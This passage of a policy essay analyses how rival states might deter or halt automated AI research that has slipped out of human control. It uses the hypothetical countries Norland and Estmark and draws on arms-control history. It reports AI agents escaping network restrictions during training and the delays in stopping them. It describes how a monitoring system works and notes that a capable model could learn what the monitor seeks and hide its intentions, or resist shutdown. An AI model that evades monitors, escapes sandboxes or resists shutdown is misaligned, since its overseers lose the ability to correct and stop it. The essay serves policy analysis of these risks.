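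In *Ahead of Beijing*, policy experts Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a similar attempt. During six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April, they argued that loss of control is a serious risk, and Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting early signs of it. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue. They report their own arguments in much more detail than their hosts' responses, so readers cannot judge whether they changed anyone's mind.

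Talks are probably better at showing each side what the other fears than at converting sceptics. That could be enough for the two governments with a *C* of 1, which need only raise their confidence in each other from 50 to 70 per cent. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, sets a similarly modest goal for official talks, which is to help each side understand the other's fears well enough that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. She also wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest. Amodei's warning would have been harder to dismiss if he had kept it separate from his request about chips.

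#### Costly restraint by one side

Norland could show that it was sincere by halting its automated research before Estmark agreed to anything. In the calculation, pausing while the other side races leaves a state with a *C* of 0.5 worse off by about 0.080 and a state with a *C* of 3 better off by 0.040, so only a frightened government would do it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, show why gestures short of a halt might fail. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Spending money up front proves little, because an aggressive state would spend it too, to avoid an attack while it waited for its chance. They see more promise in costs that a state recovers only if it keeps its word, such as assets in escrow, though the gain from breaking its word might outweigh any deposit. A real halt is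 more convincing because the state gives up progress towards that gain. Estmark would still want to check that the work had stopped and not moved somewhere secret.

But Norland can prove that it is afraid without proving that its fear is justified. Estmark, with its *C* of 0.5, would keep racing, now with less competition. A rival with a *C* of 1 could be persuaded to pause, since it was already willing and only doubted that Norland would. Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm can pause alone and benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster, so their result also depends on the rival having that wish. Unilateral restraint can therefore win over a rival only if that rival already believes in the danger. If Norland does not know whether its rival does, it could begin with a short, visible pause, and so lose less if the rival keeps racing.

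### The same line for different reasons

Norland and Estmark may not need to settle their argument. Both want to forbid fully automated research, Norland because the resulting AI might escape and Estmark because Norland might use the AI to dominate. Both prefer a joint pause, which each values at 0.500, to a race, which Norland values at −0.025 and Estmark at 0.350. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, without trust.

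A narrow red line would suit a pact between rival states better than a general slowdown. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that senior Chinese advisers at a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 rejected American calls to slow down but said that safety rules should target risky systems. One of them, Gao Wen, said that "development is paramount". An adviser with that view might still accept a ban on research that no human directs, if laboratories could still improve their models in other ways.

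However, the two governments would want to enforce different things. Norland would worry about a small laboratory whose agents worked unsupervised, even if it was years behind. Estmark would hardly care about that laboratory, but it would closely watch Norland's largest data centres, including those where people supervised everything. If a breach occurred, Estmark might be satisfied with a copy of the resulting model, but Norland would think a second copy doubled the danger. The governments could postpone some of these arguments by leaving the text vague, but inspectors would face them within the first month.

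The agreement would also depend on two separate fears, either of which could fade. Estmark might pull ahead and stop worrying about domination, or Norland might decide that it had solved the problem of control. Patell and Guest warn that a state's intentions can change with its leaders, or because new power tempts the same leaders. If each government has one reason to keep to the line, and each reason has an independent 10 per cent chance of lapsing in any year, the chance that both reasons survive for five years is about 35 per cent. If each government had both reasons, and either was enough, the chance that both governments still had a reason after five years would be about 69 per cent. These figures are invented, but they give Norland some reason to keep trying to persuade Estmark to worry about control too after they sign.

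Norland would also need to inspect Estmark throughout, because Estmark would still gain 0.026 by racing in secret. Estmark would insist on inspecting Norland too, since it could not be sure that Norland's fear was genuine. If Norland's researchers made a major advance with humans in charge at every step, Norland would have kept to the line, but Estmark would have lost its reason for signing.

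## Can a state be deterred if its AI project may already be beyond its control?

Suppose Estmark's inspectors discover that AI agents in Norland's largest laboratory have spent a month designing their own successor. Estmark demands a halt. Norland's leaders might refuse, they might want to comply but find that they can't, or they might not yet know that anything is wrong.

In MIRI's analysis of MAIM, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line. Its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly, and they must have the means and the will to carry out their threat. The threatened loss must outweigh the possible gain, and the state must respond to incentives. The list needs an eighth condition, that the state is still able to comply.

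### What works in each situation

Estmark's best approach depends on whether Norland knows it has a problem and whether it can still stop the project.

| | Norland can still stop the project | Norland can no longer stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Norland knows there is a problem | A threat, with an assurance | Offered help |
| Norland does not know | A warning, with evidence | A warning, then disablement from outside if necessary |

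If Norland knows that it is losing control of its system and can still shut it down, it already has a selfish reason to do so. But its leaders might gamble on fixing the fault while the agents keep working. Estmark can use a threat to persuade them to halt, provided it also promises not to use the halt to pull ahead.

If Norland could stop its project but sees no danger in it, a threat might make it stop, but it would probably start again once it felt safe from attack. Evidence of the danger should have a more lasting effect. Developers sometimes miss serious faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI noticed these failures itself and paused access, but if agents misbehave on somebody else's computers, someone abroad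 may notice first.

Once Norland knows about the problem and cannot stop the system, even an enormous threat will not halt it. The threat may make matters worse by leading Norland to spend its time defending the data centre against Estmark. Estmark would do better to help, for example by sending experts, warning its own companies, and denying the system computing power on Estmark's territory. Norland might even ask Estmark to help disable the project, unlikely as that sounds, and a government that has asked for help is much less likely to retaliate.

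In the worst case, Norland has lost the ability to stop its system and doesn't know it. A warning from Estmark will not stop the system, but it may persuade Norland to accept help. If Norland dismisses the warning, Estmark can only try to disable the project from outside. Norland would see that as an unprovoked attack on a valuable project that was going well.

Estmark may struggle to tell which situation it faces, because a government that cannot stop its AI project looks much like one that refuses to. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project and ignores demands for transparency despite repeated escalation, other states will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. That conclusion is reasonable if the government is in full control, but a project that nobody can stop would also keep running despite every warning, and its frightened government might fortify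 the site as well.

Estmark could therefore begin by asking Norland to halt the project for one hour at an agreed time, while inspectors watched. Norland would lose very little by agreeing. If it tried and failed, both governments would learn that Norland could not reliably stop the project, which they would urgently need to know. A successful test would be less informative, since a system might stop for an hour and still resist a permanent shutdown.

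### Stopping what has already begun

Schelling coined the word "compellence" for using threats to make an opponent stop or undo something it has already begun. He thought this was usually harder than deterrence, in which a state can announce a line and wait. Compellence requires the state to set a deadline and say how much compliance is enough, and its opponent has to back down publicly.

Money already spent also makes compellence harder. Suppose a finished system would be worth 100 to Norland and cost 40 to build, and sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of destroying it. Before starting, Norland expects to get back 30 for its 40, so the threat deters it. Once it has spent the 40, the same threat fails, because Norland expects 30 from continuing and nothing from stopping. It would then gain by continuing as long as the system had any chance of surviving.

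Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a similar objection to MAIM. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state would be essentially no worse off if it were attacked than if it halted AI development itself, since it would lose the programme either way. Even a believable threat might therefore fail to make the state stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't completely stop a determined state. They would tie the threat to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, to give the rival a reason to choose safer ones. They also expect that a state that carried on anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research.

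In the example, suppose Norland could switch to human-supervised research, worth 35 to it, and that an attack would destroy this option too. Norland would then switch if it thought sabotage had more than a 65 per cent chance of success. If protecting the automated project would cost another 30, the threshold would fall to 35 per cent. The objection is therefore good against a threat to a state's whole AI programme, but much weaker against a threat to fully automated research alone.

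But Norland can switch to supervised research only if its people can still do the work. If they now understand it so poorly that supervised research would be worth only 5, the threshold rises from 35 to 65 per cent. Estmark would do better to make its demand early, while Norland's researchers can still take over from the agents.

Persuasion can also partly replace a threat. If Norland came to believe that the risk of losing control cut the finished system's average value from 100 to 30, it would switch to supervised research without being threatened.

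Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be reliable enough to make the threat work. Developers can often restart from an earlier version, so he expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. In tabletop exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly. He had not seen any attack in these games halt AI development, though he calls this a limited sample. If sabotage can only cause delay, he argues, a state would have to threaten broader punishment, with a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation. He also acknowledges that risk-averse leaders might hold back even when the odds favoured going ahead.

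A delay could still be valuable if people had not yet lost control of the project. Three extra months might be enough for researchers to understand what their agents had built, though they might instead spend that time trying to catch up on the work they had missed.

### When a company runs the project

In the United States, private companies build the most advanced AI, so a foreign threat can stop a project only indirectly. The government has to believe the threat and act on it, the company has to obey, and the system has to stop. If the chances of these three steps are 70, 80 and 90 per cent, the threat has only about a 50 per cent chance of working.

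American politicians disagree about who should control a kill switch for AI. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave that control with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it worked.

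If a model reaches the "critical" risk level in OpenAI's safety policy, the company has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the promise is voluntary, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out. A foreign government that relied on it would be trusting OpenAI's judgement of its own product.

Private ownership can also change how a government sees its choices. A government has to decide to continue a project it runs itself, but a company's project continues unless the government steps in. Abecassis suggests that officials may fear that stepping in would spoil their country's chance of winning, so a threat has to overcome that fear too.

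Beijing could probably stop a Chinese laboratory faster than Washington could stop all the American ones. Jason Ross Arnold observes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that leading Chinese companies have close ties to the state and must assist it at any time, while at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models. But Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, so Washington might be slower to learn that one needed stopping.

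### How quickly can developers stop their own systems?

OpenAI twice halted some of its most advanced work in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring. Under the new rules, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately.

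A real incident soon tested the rules. On 20 September, an agent in training was working on a search task using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and began sending questions to a public chatbot. According to Stan, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

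So detection was fairly quick, but stopping was slow. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the formal argument that the training was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) notes that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

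After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), but said it would not resume training the affected model. A leading developer was therefore able and willing to stop valuable work without a foreign threat, although it did so for less than two weeks and after an incident it had noticed itself.

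In November OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of models in training, and can raise an alarm or pause a job directly. Once a person or the monitor marks a job to be stopped, the computers refuse its next request to run the model. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, they refuse all such requests until it works again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others.

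This is a big improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds are counted only from the decision to stop. If a similar incident took as long to detect as September's did, and the monitor then paused the job automatically, the agent would still have had nearly 13 minutes online. For an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person, that is about 21 hours of work. At the same speed, the actual delay in September, counted from the first successful question, would amount to about 270 hours of work, or nearly seven working weeks.

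Control Room would be less useful against a system that had left the company's computers, because a copy running elsewhere would not need its permission. Stan reports that experts have similar doubts about kill switches. Large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to withstand any single failure, and a company may not control all of them.

The monitor also has to recognise trouble, and it relies partly on the model's written reasoning to do so. Fortune notes research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's Pachocki said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions. That might work for present models, but a more capable one might work out what the monitor looks for and behave well until stopping it would make no difference.

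September's shutdown also gives outsiders little evidence about a system that resists. The agent was looking for answers to a search task, and staff ended its run by hand. Nobody has shown that a company could stop a far more capable system that tried to keep running.

It is also unclear when people would choose to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman described OpenAI's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably act as intended. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping all of its work. Developers know that their models have faults and judge those faults manageable. If one of those judgements turned out to be wrong, a known problem would become one the developer could no longer stop, perhaps without the developer noticing the change.

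### Would rivals have enough time?

A state trying to compel another needs time to make a demand, see whether the other complies, and apply more pressure if it doesn't. Suppose Estmark plans five steps of two weeks each. The ten weeks it needs would fit easily within an intelligence recursion that takes six months. If the recursion takes three weeks, as Abecassis fears it might, Estmark can complete only one step.

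Even six months may be too short, because the pressure has to succeed while Norland can still stop the project. If Norland loses that ability after about two months, Estmark has time for four steps. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years is only partly reassuring, because it is for the time until superintelligence, and Estmark has to compel Norland before Norland's people lose control.

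Abecassis objects more broadly that waiting until agents capable of a recursion begin work means reacting as late as possible. The distance between acceptable work, such as letting agents write software, and a decisive advantage might be very short. He also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry it out. He would prefer much earlier red lines, drawn when advanced chips are made or when large amounts of computing power are gathered in one place.

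Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion might prove too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, but reply that inspections set up under MAIM could then help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. This brings the two sides quite close, though they still disagree about whether threats could bring about the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not rush to accept inspection without a strong reason.

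The mild early steps of escalation could work well to warn a government that doesn't know its project alarms anyone. They would have no effect on a government that already knows and can't stop the project, unless they came with an offer of help.

### Threats that may not be believable

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker in almost every respect. The victim of a nuclear attack knows who launched it and can be nearly certain of striking back. AI progress is gradual and hard to see, and sabotage might fail. Another difference they list is that nuclear weapons are inert, so a state can keep them for decades without much fear that they will launch themselves, whereas an advanced AI might act without anyone's permission.

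They also doubt that a state would carry out its threat. Since the United States might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard, since it doesn't depend on retaliation. They add that nuclear deterrence has survived conditions that strained its assumptions. They think most of the dangers critics describe, such as attacks based on poor intelligence, come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

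The last reply is partly right, because two frightened governments might attack each other's data centres even if nobody had proposed a doctrine for it. But a doctrine that treats sabotage as a normal response could make an attack easier to order. Wildeford and Delaney's argument about China is also weaker if the fear is loss of control, because a government has much less hope of bargaining with a superintelligence that nobody controls than with a dominant state.

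*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of conditions that make states more likely to attack a rival's AI project. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, much depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. The newsletter describes a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI could become may make leaders more inclined to attack, but keeping them uninformed is also dangerous. Warnings about loss of control could work both ways too, since a warning that persuades Norland to stop might also convince Estmark that waiting is too dangerous.

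### Attacking the wrong project

Before Estmark disables a project, it has to know that the project is out of control. Arnold thinks even the simpler task of judging a rival's progress may be too hard, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data may matter as much as chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials and many leading developers in January 2025 when it released R1, a model developed with far less infrastructure than American companies needed. A stockpile of chips could also cause a false alarm if its owner only wanted to expand ordinary cloud services.

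Human control is even harder to see from outside, because a data centre looks the same whether or not people understand the work inside it. Suppose one in twenty suspicious projects is out of control. Suppose also that Estmark's intelligence service correctly flags nine out of ten of those, but wrongly flags one in ten of the others. If Estmark attacked every project it flagged, about two in three attacks would hit projects that people still controlled.

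More inspections would mean fewer mistakes. But Arnold warns that the spying needed to watch a rival can also help a state steal the rival's technology, and may raise tensions. He describes how each side might come to believe it must strike first because the other is about to. The chance of a sudden advance in AI makes waiting for better information look dangerous.

### Could disruption make control worse?

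An attack on a project that is still under control might cause the accident it was meant to prevent, because it could damage the systems that monitor the agents and leave the agents running. OpenAI's decision to stop research jobs whenever Control Room fails is a sensible protection against this, and rival states could reasonably ask each other's laboratories to do the same. An attack might also drive away experienced staff, or lead a government to move the work hurriedly to a secret site with fewer checks.

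If the system has already copied itself elsewhere, disabling the original data centre would not stop it and might destroy the records researchers need to understand it. If this led to war, the two countries would find it harder to search for the copies together.

Suppose an attack has an even chance of stopping a project that is out of control, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of control in a project that isn't. Estmark would then expect an attack to reduce the danger only if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the project is already out of control. If it puts that chance at one in ten, it would expect an attack to make a loss of control more likely. Counting the damage from any war would raise the threshold.

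Based on these figures, it seems better to help Norland regain control whenever it will accept help. It seems that outsiders should disable a project only as a last resort, when people have very probably lost control of it and its government can't or won't act.

Some of MAIM's critics would not rely on threats at all. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that states have less to fear from a rival's success and less reason to start a conflict over it.

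A state that expected to survive its rival's success would be under less pressure to strike first. That would ease the fear of domination a good deal, but it would help less with a system that nobody controls. If data centres became harder to disable, a foreign government would also find it harder to stop such a system for everyone's benefit. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Their advice makes most sense for a project whose owners may one day need someone else to shut it down.

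### Would a state hide an accident?

Fear of attack gives governments a reason for secrecy. Arnold expects that a state might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced, and calls this a rational way to avoid sabotage. A state that had briefly lost control of a system could have the same motive for hiding the accident, because admitting it would reveal to a rival that the project was both advanced and dangerous.

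Suppose Norland's researchers have a 70 per cent chance of regaining control alone and an 85 per cent chance with Estmark's help. A disaster would again take each country from 50 points to −100, so the help is worth 22.5 points to Norland on average. If Norland would lose 75 points in an attack, it should ask for help only if doing so raises the chance of an attack by less than 30 percentage points. Estmark also gains 22.5 points on average from an honest report, so by making threats it may deprive itself of information it badly needs.

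Estmark can encourage Norland to report accidents by treating hidden ones much more harshly than reported ones. If Estmark discovered half of all hidden accidents and attacked after 80 per cent of those discoveries, Norland would face a 40 per cent chance of attack for hiding an accident. It would be safer reporting the accident if Estmark attacked after only 10 per cent of honest reports. States have already signed treaties on reporting nuclear accidents, so there is a precedent for such a rule.

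Estmark's promise not to attack will be hardest to believe when the accident is worst. If Norland reports a small break-out that it has already contained, Estmark has little reason to attack. If Norland says it can't stop the system, Estmark has more reason than ever to break its promise and try to disable the system. The two governments could agree in advance that a state reporting such an emergency will also invite its rival to help shut the system down, and on what terms. Reporting minor incidents would give them some practice.

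Secrecy could also delay the shutdown. A large data centre that suddenly stopped operating might attract attention, so a government that wanted to hide an accident might keep a dangerous system running while its engineers looked for a repair, especially if officials expected an attack.

The same fear can discourage reporting within a country. A company that expects the government to close its project may not report a fault, and an engineer who expects to lose their job may not tell the company. The government would then be unaware of a problem that some of its citizens knew about, and it would find foreign warnings less believable. A developer will sometimes report an embarrassing failure under political pressure. OpenAI published its account of the September incident within a week, while lawmakers were pressing for mandatory kill switches, though it did not risk a missile strike by doing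 so.

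## When have rivals accepted limits on a danger they shared?

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. This agreement is the closest precedent for requiring a state to report that it has lost control of its AI. The table compares it with six other attempts by rivals to limit a danger they shared.

| Case | Did the danger threaten its owner too? | Did both sides believe in it? | Could each side check on the other? | Did the limit hold? |
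|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, through nuclear war | Not fully | Only through intrusive inspections | They never agreed |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes, through accidental war | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Barely | Apparently |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Yes, through an arms race | Largely | Yes, mostly by satellite | For almost 30 years, with one serious breach |
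| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes, through accidents and epidemics | Not enough to stop the Soviet Union | Hardly | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Nunn-Lugar programme, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Largely | For about two decades |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | Apparently | No | Too early to say |

Rivals have agreed fairly readily to warn each other and to keep people in charge of weapons, but much less readily to give up something that might win a war, though seven cases are too few to prove a rule.

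### Warning each other

Before the Cuban missile crisis, both superpowers had proposed better communications between their leaders, but the Soviet Union offered this only as part of a much larger disarmament programme. After the crisis, the United States suggested adopting such measures one at a time. Six months later the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). The hotline was a teleprinter cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as backup. Each government maintained its own end and promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

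Neither side gave up any military power by signing the hotline agreement, and compliance was easy to check because each side could see whether messages arrived. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean. The two governments have modernised it several times. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step" and hoped that broader agreements would follow.

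The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such limits in the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971). Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to improve them "as it deems necessary". If an unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war, the two must notify each other immediately, and the weapon's owner must try to make it harmless or destroy it. They must also notify each other if their missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if this could create a risk of nuclear war.

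Norland and Estmark could sign an agreement similar to the 1971 one. Each would maintain its own controls on AI agents, tell the other if agents escaped or began training a successor without permission, and try to shut them down. Each would also report strange activity on its own networks, where the other's runaway system might first show up. Neither would have to open its laboratories or stop any research, which would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would do little to prevent an accident. Like the 1971 agreement, it would have no inspections, so a government that kept quiet about an accident might never get caught.

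The agreement has no end date, and the two governments reaffirmed it in a 1988 treaty on missile launches, which Russian Life (2009) reprints. They had also set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange notifications. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that staff test the line with human contact every two hours. They think these have proved their worth, but concede that the centres' contribution is hard to measure.

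### Helping a rival keep control

By early 1991, American officials worried less about a deliberate Soviet attack than about Moscow losing control of some of its weapons, according to Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). That August, an attempted coup left it unclear for several days who had authority over the Soviet strategic forces. The United States responded with a unilateral initiative to lower the alert levels of strategic forces and speed up disarmament.

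In late November, Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme later paid to guard, move and dismantle them. By 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up all the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

The United States paid to protect weapons that had been aimed at its cities because it feared them more if nobody controlled them. Estmark would have a similar reason to help Norland regain control of an AI project. But the Soviet state was collapsing and short of money, and its successors accepted help when they wanted good relations with Washington. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014, when relations were much worse. A confident rival in the middle of a race would be less willing to let foreign engineers into its most secret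 laboratory.

### Keeping people in charge

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the point.

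Of the seven cases, only this one is an understanding between Washington and Beijing about AI. It is encouraging that they could agree at all, but they gave up very little by accepting the principle. A leader who can order a nuclear attack does not want to hand that power to a machine. Leaders may feel differently about AI research, which they have never directed personally and which might go faster without people.

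The statement also doesn't define human control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because there are no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable. A president who has a few minutes to decide, and knows only what an AI has concluded from the warning data, would arguably satisfy the principle. The problem would be harder for automated research, because a laboratory makes thousands of research decisions a day, whereas a president may never have to make a launch decision.

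### The failure to control the bomb

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous atomic work everywhere. Bernard Baruch presented the plan, under which inspectors would look for violations and no state could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

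In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) look for lessons in this period. They describe the challenge as preventing destructive uses and a dangerous arms race while still sharing the benefits of atomic energy widely. Much of the difficulty lay in the order of the steps, which created the kind of commitment problem that Fearon described. The American plan required the Soviet Union to accept inspections while the United States still had the bomb, and the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before it knew whether the controls worked.

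In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a study of how the world came to depend on nuclear weapons, Rendall emphasises belief instead. "Macrosecuritisation" means treating something as a threat to all humanity that justifies extraordinary measures. Rendall's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, explains that leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, or even a world government. But Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the danger, they had built so much around the bomb that getting rid of it would have been difficult and expensive.

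Nuclear weapons also seemed useful, because people thought they made major wars less frequent. Rendall argues that relying on them is a bad bargain over many generations but may look like a good one to each. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, a president who serves eight years has a 92 per cent chance of leaving office before one happens, though a war is more likely than not within 70 years. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war might well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems.

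Rendall thinks the same could happen with AI, but does not regard it as certain. Rendall quotes Yudkowsky and Soares, who imagine companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. A laboratory that hands over a few more tasks to AI every month is in much the same position. Rendall also doubts that anyone will solve the problem of controlling AI once and for all. Many people instead see superintelligence as a danger that humanity has to get through only once, unlike nuclear war, which remains possible every year.

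Rendall's argument is a good reason to agree on a red line early, before companies and armies depend on automated research. I doubt that belief in the danger alone would have saved the Baruch Plan, since Stalin might have refused to leave the Americans as the only ones with the bomb even if he had been terrified of it. AI is easier in this respect because neither Washington nor Beijing has superintelligence yet, so a line drawn now would not require one of them to disarm first.

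### Giving up a shield

The main exception to the pattern is the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty, 1972), in which both superpowers promised not to build a missile shield for their whole territory. A country with a reliable shield could attack without fearing retaliation. Each chose to remain vulnerable, partly because limiting defences would reduce the pressure to build more missiles to overwhelm them. This is the clearest case of rivals giving up a possibly decisive advantage, though neither had a working nationwide shield at the time.

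The negotiators chose limits that each side could check from a distance. Each side could defend two sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 launchers at each. New early-warning radars could be built only along a country's own borders, facing outwards, so that they could not help defend the interior. Both sides agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other means each used to check compliance, and they set up a joint commission to discuss doubtful cases.

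These rules helped to expose the most serious breach. In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Work stopped in October 1988. A year later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reports that the Soviets had only just begun to take it down by the following May.

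According to an official American account of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, whenever the United States raised a concern, either the Soviet activity stopped or more information settled the matter. This took more than five years at Krasnoyarsk, even though the building there was 30 storeys high.

The two sides also disagreed about which missile defences were forbidden, and in November 1993 they began talks on how to distinguish these from permitted defences against shorter-range missiles. Podvig recounts that the Americans wanted to classify a system by the speed of the targets in its tests, while the Russians also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptor. In 1995 the United States declared one of its disputed systems legal without waiting for an agreement, and began testing it. The protocols signed in September 1997 left the most serious questions open.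 Negotiators of limits on automated AI research would face a similar choice between limiting what a system has done in tests and limiting what it might be able to do.

The ABM Treaty ended because the United States no longer wanted it. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, argued that the main threats now came from terrorists and rogue states, and gave the required six months' notice. Putin (2001), in *Response to the U.S. decision to withdraw from the ABM treaty*, called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russian missiles could get through missile defences. Russia withdrew from START II, an agreement to cut nuclear weapons, as soon as the ABM Treaty lapsed, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002). A red line on automated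 research could end the same way, without any cheating, if one government came to think it had more to gain by crossing it.

### A ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke

Germ weapons are dangerous to the country that makes them, and the Soviet Union knew this early. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how a scientist at a military laboratory unknowingly caught plague in 1937 and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people, and all three died. The Kremlin moved the institute to an island far from the capital, but the work continued. A government that fears an accident may move dangerous work somewhere safer instead of stopping it.

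In November 1969, Richard Nixon unconditionally renounced germ warfare for the United States. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of Bacteriological (Biological) and Toxin Weapons* (1972), the Americans thought a ban on germ weapons would be easier than one on chemical weapons, because many states kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would want reliable assurance that others were giving theirs up before they did the same. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning both together, but dropped this demand in 1971.

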